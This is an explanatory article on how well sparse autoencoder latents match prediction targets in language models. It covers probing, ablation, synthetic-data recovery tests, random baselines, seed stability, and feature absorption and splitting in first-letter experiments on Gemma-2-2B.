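# How well sparse autoencoder latents match a prediction target, and how to select the ones that do

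## Sparse autoencoders and what it means to match a target

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger network from a few active units, called latents. Researchers mostly apply SAEs to language models, in the hope that each latent will represent one thing a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or an error in computer code. Someone who wants to use an SAE often already has a variable in mind, such as harmful intent in a user's request or the profession of the person a text describes. This variable is called the target, and it is specified by labels or by a desired behaviour. SAE training uses no information about the target, so researchers have to measure how well the latents match it.

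### Activations and how an SAE takes them apart

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between two layers, the model's state for one token is a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token.

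Single numbers in these vectors seldom have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm when only a few properties are present at once. Below, "feature" means a property that the model itself represents in this way, and "latent" means an SAE's estimate of one.

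An SAE works in two steps. First, the encoder computes a value for each latent i by taking a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector x, adding a bias, and applying ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then builds a reconstruction x̂ by adding up one fixed vector per latent, scaled by that latent's value, plus a constant c.

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

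The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. An SAE normally has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Almost all latents are zero on any given token. In their SAEs, the average number of active latents per token, written L0, was below 300, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

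Training adjusts the weights to minimize the following loss, averaged over many activations from ordinary text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used this form of the loss in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, and λ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and latent activity. Halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its decoder direction would halve its penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers therefore fix the decoder directions at length one, or multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

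The L1 penalty makes latents underestimate how strongly their directions are present in the activation. If a direction is present with size a and its latent has value f, the loss for that latent is (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This loss is smallest at f = a − λ/2, which is λ/2 below the true size. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives this shrinkage as a reason to penalise the number of active latents rather than their values.

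Four common types of SAE share the reconstruction term but differ in how they decide which latents stay active. The ReLU SAE is described above. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes the others, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled this design to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced the BatchTopK SAE in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so the number of active latents can range from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets the latent to zero below it, and penalises L0 directly.

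The first results on language models raised high hopes. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the method could become a foundation for later work on understanding models, and hoped it would make models more transparent and steerable. A month later, Bricken and colleagues listed what a good decomposition would allow, including monitoring a network for a specific feature and changing its behaviour in predictable ways. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, sycophancy, security vulnerabilities and bioweapons, though they cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of such latents. In a few case studies, they also computed directions from the same handful of labelled examples they had used to find a latent. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and most failed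 to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the latent succeeded. If that result had held in general, a user with a target would only have had to look up the right latent.

### Why the target is absent from the loss

The SAE's training loss depends only on the activation, its reconstruction and the latents, so labeling every training token for harmful intent would not change the trained weights.

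Templeton and colleagues, who built large SAEs, called their objective "only a proxy" for interpretability. Gao and colleagues, who also built large SAEs, pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, but would reveal no structure. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues therefore treat the recovery of a specified structure as a separate endpoint from reconstruction and sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives the gap between the SAE loss and the ideal loss, which is the error in reconstructing the true features. The gap is zero if the SAE recovers the features perfectly. Otherwise it depends largely on how much the feature directions overlap inside the model,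 which SAE training cannot change because the model is fixed.

A simple case shows what the loss favours. Suppose an activation is a sum of directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and that direction j is present with size aⱼ (zero when the property is absent). Suppose also that the SAE reconstructs everything except direction j. The error vector is then aⱼ times that direction, and its squared length is aⱼ². Averaged over all tokens, leaving the direction out costs

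frequency of j × mean of aⱼ² when j is present.

Nothing in this product measures how useful the direction is, to the model or to anyone else.

Suppose one direction carries the topic of the text and another, at right angles to it, carries the target. The topic direction is active on 30% of tokens at size 5, so omitting it adds 0.30 × 25 = 7.5 to the average squared reconstruction error. The target direction is active on 2% of tokens at size 2, so omitting it adds 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, about a ninetieth as much. (The constant c can supply each direction's average value, which lowers the two figures to 5.25 and about 0.078, but the gap is still large.) Yet the dot product of the activation and the target direction is 2 whenever the target is present and 0 whenever it is absent, regardless of the topic, so a classifier with a handful of labels could put its cutoff at 1 and never make a mistake.

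An SAE with millions of latents has room for both, but it may still use the extra latents on topics. If real topics vary a little in direction, a second topic latent that removes an error worth just 1.1% of that 7.5 reduces the loss by more than a target latent would. Sparsity is another obstacle. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, a target latent removes 4 units of error on each token where it fires but adds λ to the loss, so it stops being worthwhile once λ exceeds 4, while the topic latent remains worthwhile up to 25. If a TopK SAE has one slot left on a token where both are present, keeping the topic gives a lower error.

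The product above is only a guide to which directions an SAE will cover, because real feature directions are not all at right angles and latents for other properties can carry part of a target. Two findings from trained models agree with it. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance that a concept had its own latent rose with its frequency in text, passing one half at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with roughly a billion latents in use. A combination of latents may still identify a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State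 would together pick out New York City.

How large a feature is, as well as how often it occurs, affects how many latents an SAE devotes to it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a case study by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had two. When Braun and colleagues replaced that direction's value with values from other inputs, on tokens after the first, the model's output hardly changed.

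### Probes, ablation and steering

To find out whether a target is present in the activations, researchers train a dense probe, a linear classifier that uses labels and the whole activation vector. It computes a weighted sum w · x + b and converts the result into a probability. Such a probe would find the target direction in the example above. A dense probe is a natural baseline for an SAE because it can combine every dimension freely. If the probe succeeds and the latents fail, the information was in the activation but the SAE did not make it easy to reach. However, the probe may succeed by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has no stable link to the target.

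A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses only k latents. A selection rule first ranks all the latents by relevance to the target, and the classifier then uses the top k. One common rule compares each latent's mean activation on positive and negative examples. The probe tests whether a single latent represents the target when k = 1, or whether a small group does when k is larger.

The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Ties matter for latents because latents are so often zero. A latent that fires on 60% of the positives and none of the negatives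 has an AUC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, because the other 40% of positives tie with the negatives at zero.

Probes only read. To learn what a latent does, researchers change its value while the model runs and look at the output. If v is the new value, the edited activation is

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Setting v to zero removes the latent's contribution, which is called ablation. Setting v high is a form of steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. Steering can also use a direction that doesn't come from an SAE, such as a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations of two sets of texts.

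The formula edits the original activation and leaves alone the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress this because an experimenter who substitutes the edited reconstruction also discards that remainder, and so measures the effects of the edit and the loss together. The remainder can be large. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

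### Three senses of "match"

A latent may match a target in the sense of predicting it, so that its value is higher when the target is present. Gao and colleagues measured this on 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, covering properties such as sentiment and the language of a text, by fitting a probe to each latent separately and keeping the best one for each task. On GPT-4, the scores improved as SAE training went on, even though that training used no labels, and they were better than the scores from the same test on single dimensions of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model to have.

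A stricter sense of matching requires that the latent respond only to the target. A latent can predict a rare target well without meeting this requirement. For example, if a target is present on one token in a thousand, a binary latent that fires on 99% of those tokens and 1% of all others has an AUC of 0.99. But because the other tokens are so numerous, about 91% of its firings are false alarms. It would therefore be a poor monitor, and naming it after the target would be misleading.

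In the remaining, causal sense, a latent matches a target if changing the latent changes the behaviour in question. The labels then describe what the model does, which may be most of what matters to a user who wants to control it. Some selection rules for steering therefore use an output score, which rates a latent by its effect on the model's output rather than by the text that activates it.

One of the most thorough checks of a single latent, by Bricken and colleagues, covers all three. They studied a latent for Arabic script in their one-layer model. Arabic script is an easy target to define because it has its own characters. It made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The latent was less complete than it was specific. In random examples, it did not fire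 on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired instead. Its activity correlated at 0.74 with a computed score for Arabic script. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and the text the model produced with the latent held at its maximum also fitted the interpretation. These last two results are independent evidence because the SAE had never seen the model's output during training. However, Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because it was easy to analyze, so it shows how good a match can be but is weak evidence about the typical latent.

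Other latents pass one test and fail another. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires almost only on apostrophes and whose ablation mainly lowers the model's prediction of a following "s", as in "let's". It does well on the strict and causal tests but fails as a detector of apostrophes, because other latents handle those in "we'll" and "don't". Such gaps can come from splitting, where several latents divide one concept, or from absorption, where a specialised latent takes over some cases of a general one. Descriptions can hide these gaps or overstate how much a latent covers. For example, Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an automated method gave the explanation "stop" a high score.

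A latent can predict a target well but have little causal effect, or the reverse. The same issue arises with single neurons. Shi and colleagues report a study by Gurnee and colleagues of neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron increased the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model had a neuron that detected French but barely depended on it. An ablation can also have a small effect because the model carries the same information along two routes, so removing either one changes little even though the model uses both.

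A large effect from editing a latent also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the latent that way. Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They made such edits in contexts where the latent was normally inactive, so the result shows what the direction can do when its value is set artificially. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a clearer example from Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combined two components. One varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Copying the direction's value from one input to another carried the signal from the first component to the second and changed the model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using.

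## Synthetic data with known features

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so when latents match a target poorly, the SAE may have missed the feature or the model may never have had it. Synthetic data removes this ambiguity because researchers choose the feature directions themselves. They add a few of these directions together to make each activation, train an SAE on the activations, and compare its decoder directions with the originals.

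### What four types of SAE recovered

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used synthetic activations built from 3,200 features, each a random unit vector in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, which occurred independently. The TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from nested subsets of its latents, which pushes more general features into the first latents.

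Each true feature's best match was the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With 3,200 random decoder directions, the best match would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.34.

In the first experiment, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8.

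In the second experiment, the feature frequencies had a long tail, as they do in real models, ranging from about 6% of samples to about 3 in a million. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Omitting a feature adds reconstruction error equal to its frequency times its mean squared size, which explains much of the second result. Sizes followed the same distribution for every feature, so this error varied only with frequency. The most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% make up almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well while omitting most of the features.

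In the first experiment, omitting any feature would have added the same reconstruction error, so differences in that error cannot explain the results. Three types of SAE found sets of directions other than the true features that reconstructed the data fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its hard limit on active latents allows fewer such alternatives.

Real features also co-occur and form hierarchies, which this test leaves out. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger synthetic model with both properties and 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. None of their SAEs recovered the features perfectly, and Matryoshka SAEs did best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same synthetic model, TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery,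 so neither ranking reliably shows which type to use on a real model.

### Random directions on real activations

On real activations, researchers have to rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether those tests can tell a trained SAE from one with random parts. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

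- The random decoder has decoder directions fixed at random values, while the encoder learns normally.
- The near-random decoder can learn directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The random encoder has fixed random encoder weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They used three main tests besides reconstruction. Sparse probing fits a probe on a single latent to predict concepts such as profession, sentiment and programming language. The interpretability test has one language model describe a latent from the text that activates it, and another use that description to predict which new texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, with guessing at 0.5. Causal editing copies selected latent values from one input to another. For example, copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model give Japan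 as the country of Paris but still give French as its language.

The best handicapped versions came close to the trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, these scores don't all belong to one version. The full results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 are more mixed:

| Version | Variance explained | Probe, 1 latent | Probe, 5 latents | Causal editing |
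|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Near-random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The random decoder did well on probing but poorly on editing, and the near-random decoder did the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs had a statistically significant lead in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training helped, but much less than one would expect if these scores measured the discovery of true features.

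Part of the problem is that the tests are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests in SAEBench, a standard suite, five times on the same SAE. He found that two single-run scores on one-latent probing must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the trained SAE's score still had a standard deviation of 0.026.

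The causal editing score has a different weakness. It averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a random decoder explained none of the variance, and probes on its latents did no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same type.

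High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's features. But the handicapped SAEs could still learn a lot, so the comparison doesn't show that trained latents are no better than random ones. Probes read latent values, which the encoder computes, and two of the three versions had a fully trained encoder. The directions in the near-random decoder could also move substantially toward features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

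The random encoder is the cleanest test of whether latents detect concepts by chance. It had the lowest single-latent probing score in the table, but still beat guessing by a clear margin. A selection rule that uses labels to choose among tens of thousands of latents will find some that correlate with almost any target. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train the same three baselines alongside it.

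### Linear boundaries and the amortisation gap

A dense probe easily finds a target feature's direction when it is at right angles to all the others, but under superposition most features' directions are not. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a rule can then be linear in the features but not in the activations.

Take three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and suppose that only one is present at a time. The target is whether the diagonal feature has a size above 0.5. In terms of feature sizes this is a simple cutoff on one number. At size 0.6, the diagonal feature gives the activation (0.42, 0.42). That point is also a weighted average of three activations without the target:

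(0.42, 0.42) = 0.42 × (1, 0) + 0.42 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (0, 0)

A linear probe's score at this point is the same weighted average of its scores at the other three. If it scores those three below its cutoff, it must score this one below the cutoff too, so no linear probe can classify all four points correctly.

Sparse coding can solve the problem. It holds the directions fixed and, for each activation separately, searches for the latent values that minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty. The point (0.42, 0.42) can be built from 0.6 of the diagonal or from 0.42 of each of the other two directions. The values sum to 0.6 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the diagonal, which is the correct answer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the FISTA algorithm, which in each round adjusts all the latent values to reduce the error and then shrinks them toward zero. It takes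 a hundred or more rounds per activation.

An SAE replaces this search with a single pass through its encoder, which is much faster and is called amortisation. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best sparse code for the same directions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation. A ReLU latent is not flexible enough in the example above. It is active when w · x + b is positive, so its boundary is linear and it has the same limitation as the probe.

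A TopK SAE with k = 1 gets the example right because it keeps only the latent with the highest value. At (0.42, 0.42) that is the diagonal latent, and at (1, 0) it is the first latent. JumpReLU instead compares each latent with a fixed threshold, and BatchTopK compares each with a cutoff that is nearly constant when the batch is large. This difference may partly explain why TopK did so much better in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues.

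Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which the target was whether feature 1's size was above 0.5. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test, so a classifier that relied on the features that accompanied it in training would fail. When FISTA was given the true directions, a classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, at every scale from 50 to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained enough information to solve the task.

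When the true directions are unknown, a method has to learn them, for example by alternating between running FISTA and updating the directions. With up to 500 features, this method reached about 92% on the new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. At larger scales it fell behind the probe because it no longer found the right directions. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the probe at any scale.

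Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether poor recovery came from the encoder or the directions by keeping each SAE's directions and replacing its encoder with FISTA. They scored recovery by matching latents to true features and averaging the correlations between their values. The SAEs scored roughly 0.15–0.4 with either encoder, while alternating FISTA, which learned its own directions, scored 0.75–0.95. TopK was an exception at 100 features, where FISTA scored about 0.87 using TopK's directions.

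The published versions of this work give different causes for the failure. In the August 2026 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute it to amortisation and report that FISTA helps substantially even with an SAE's own directions. The abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning attributes it to the directions, as does a revised version from October. The evidence in the revision mostly supports this explanation, though its appendix reports that replacing the encoder closes part of the gap on new combinations.

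Other results suggest that a better search is not enough. Matching-pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, basing each choice on what the previous ones left unexplained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs improved reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, on Gemma-2-2B, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct better than ordinary SAEs but do worse on sparse probing.

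Sparse coding has so far helped only a little on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets using Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with alternating FISTA, 95.6% with the raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. The classifiers could use every latent, so the experiment doesn't test whether any single latent matches a target. The test texts also came from the same distribution as the training texts, so the results provide little evidence about new combinations.

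### Why another synthetic test found better recovery

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Liu and colleagues compressed the same 1,024 features into two sets of activations in different ways, and the two sets scored as very different on standard similarity measures. They then trained a separate TopK SAE on each set, and the latents were much more similar than the activations. When the activations had enough dimensions, the similarity approached that of SAEs trained with access to the true features.

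This problem was easier because the features were independent and equally common, and the SAEs had the correct width and number of active latents. Under the same conditions, Korznikov and colleagues also found almost perfect recovery with TopK. Their results were worse only with the other types of SAE or with long-tailed feature frequencies, neither of which Liu and colleagues tested in their synthetic experiments.

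The number of dimensions also matters. Liu and colleagues estimate that recovering k active features out of n takes roughly k ln(n/k) dimensions. This gives about 111 for their data with 32 active features, and they tested sizes well above that. It gives about 101 for the data of Korznikov and colleagues, who used 100. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that reliable recovery needed about twice the formula's value. The low number of dimensions probably made the task harder for Korznikov and colleagues, but it can't be the whole explanation, since TopK found nearly every direction in the same space when frequencies were equal.

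The measure was also less strict. Liu and colleagues used linear regression to predict one representation from the other, and a regression can combine latents freely. If an SAE had mixed two features across two latents, the regression could separate them without lowering the score. A high score therefore shows that the latents together preserve the features, which is useful for a probe with many latents, but not that any single latent matches a target.

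### Retraining with another seed

Another check works on real models and needs no list of true features. If an SAE finds features that are really there, a second SAE trained from a different random starting point (seed) should find them too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in that SAE.

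On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The stable latents in GPT-2 are evidence against the idea that trained SAEs mostly keep their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues raised this possibility because the decoder directions in their SAEs had moved little early in training, when reconstruction was already good. If two latents started from unrelated directions and each moved as far toward the same feature as the near-random decoder allows, to a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, their cosine with each other would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, too low to count as a match. The stable latents must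 have moved further, although the two groups used different models and SAE sizes.

Unstable latents tended to track surface properties. Automatically generated explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. Unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this difference by removing four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions.

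Together, the directions of the unstable latents lay mostly in a subspace, a limited part of the activation space. This subspace was nearly the same across seeds, so the unstable latents were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and put another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. The experiment shows that features sharing a plane can produce unstable latents, but not that they produce all of those in GPT-2.

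If a target lies in such a subspace, the best single latent may depend on the seed, while a probe that uses several latents is more likely to work with any seed. Measuring stability also revealed a failure that interpretability scores missed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but many of the remaining latents still received high interpretability scores.

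Seed dependence can also help select latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE of the original size with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

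## The first letter of a word

The first letter of a word is a useful target because its labels are certain, so a latent for S is wrong whenever it doesn't fire on a token that starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used this target to study latents that look right on inspection but miss cases.

### Finding the latent for a letter

Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the model. Each prompt gave solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then left out the letter for a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:". They took the activation at the new word, trained a dense probe for each letter on 80% of the words, and tested on the rest.

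They then used two rules to find the latent that best matched each letter. The first took the latent whose encoder weights had the highest cosine similarity to the dense probe. For the second, k-sparse probing, they trained a classifier on all the latents, with an L1 penalty on its weights, and ranked the latents by those weights. With k = 1, the two rules gave nearly identical results, and for most letters one or two latents clearly stood out.

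A latent's precision is the share of its firings that are on tokens starting with the right letter, and its recall is the share of those tokens on which it fires. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. The latents of every SAE had a lower average F1 than the dense probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, though the best L0 differed between letters.

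In one SAE on layer 3, latent 6510 detects tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of them, so a person reading its examples would probably name it "starts with S". But it doesn't fire on "short", which the dense probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

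Chanin and colleagues set individual latents to zero and measured the change in the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. On "short", zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. The effect of latent 1085 almost disappeared when they first removed the S probe's direction from it, so it came mostly from that direction. They call this failure absorption, because the latent for a specific word has absorbed part of a more general feature.

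### Why the loss rewards absorption

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation for "sun" is s and the activation for "short" is s + h. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs both activations perfectly, but needs two active latents for "short".

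Absorption changes two sets of weights. The encoder weights of the S latent become s − h, and the decoder direction of the "short" latent becomes s + h. The latent values are then

S latent on "sun": (s − h) · s = 1

S latent on "short": (s − h) · (s + h) = 1 − 1 = 0

"short" latent on "short": h · (s + h) = 1

The "short" latent now adds s + h by itself, so the reconstruction is still perfect and "short" needs only one active latent.

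Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version in which the "short" latent takes over a fraction δ of the S direction. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and the average L1 penalty is

λ × [P(S word other than "short") + (2 − δ) × P("short")]

This is smallest at δ = 1, which is full absorption. The proof lets the absorbing decoder direction grow to a length of √2. If the SAE fixes decoder directions at length one, the latent's value has to be √2 instead, so the sum of latent values on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 rather than to 1. Absorption still lowers the loss. With a penalty on the number of active latents, absorption lowers the loss by a full λ each time "short" occurs. In a TopK SAE, it frees a slot for another latent that can reduce other errors.

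Trained SAEs do find this solution. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on synthetic activations made from four features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorbed one when a "child" feature could occur only with its "parent". The parent latent's decoder direction still matched the parent feature perfectly. A recovery test that compares only decoder directions, as most tests on synthetic data do, would therefore miss this latent's failure. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions yet never fire together.

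Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature varied in size, its latent had a value of 0.22 if parent and child were both present at size 1, and stopped firing if the parent's size dropped to 0.75. Weaker absorption appeared even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first used k-sparse probing to find the main latents for a letter. They collected the tokens that the dense probe classified correctly but on which none of those latents fired. For each token, they estimated how much ablating each latent would lower the score for the correct letter. They counted the token as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by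 at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens starting with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider SAEs and SAEs with lower L0 had higher absorption rates, and the rate varied widely between letters. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later measured an absorption rate of 0.49 in a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

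The original measure probably underestimates absorption, since it excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. *SAEBench* (2025) counts both kinds of case. The original measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating a latent at the word itself has little effect.

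### Splitting and hedging

Splitting is a milder failure than absorption. In a layer-0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Each has a clear meaning, and together they cover the letter. The researchers counted a split whenever adding one more latent to a k-sparse probe raised F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01. Splitting, like absorption, was more common at low L0.

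Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two features, a parent and a child that appeared only when the parent did. The parent was present in 25% of samples, and the child in a fifth of those. The latent learned the parent plus about a quarter as much of the child.

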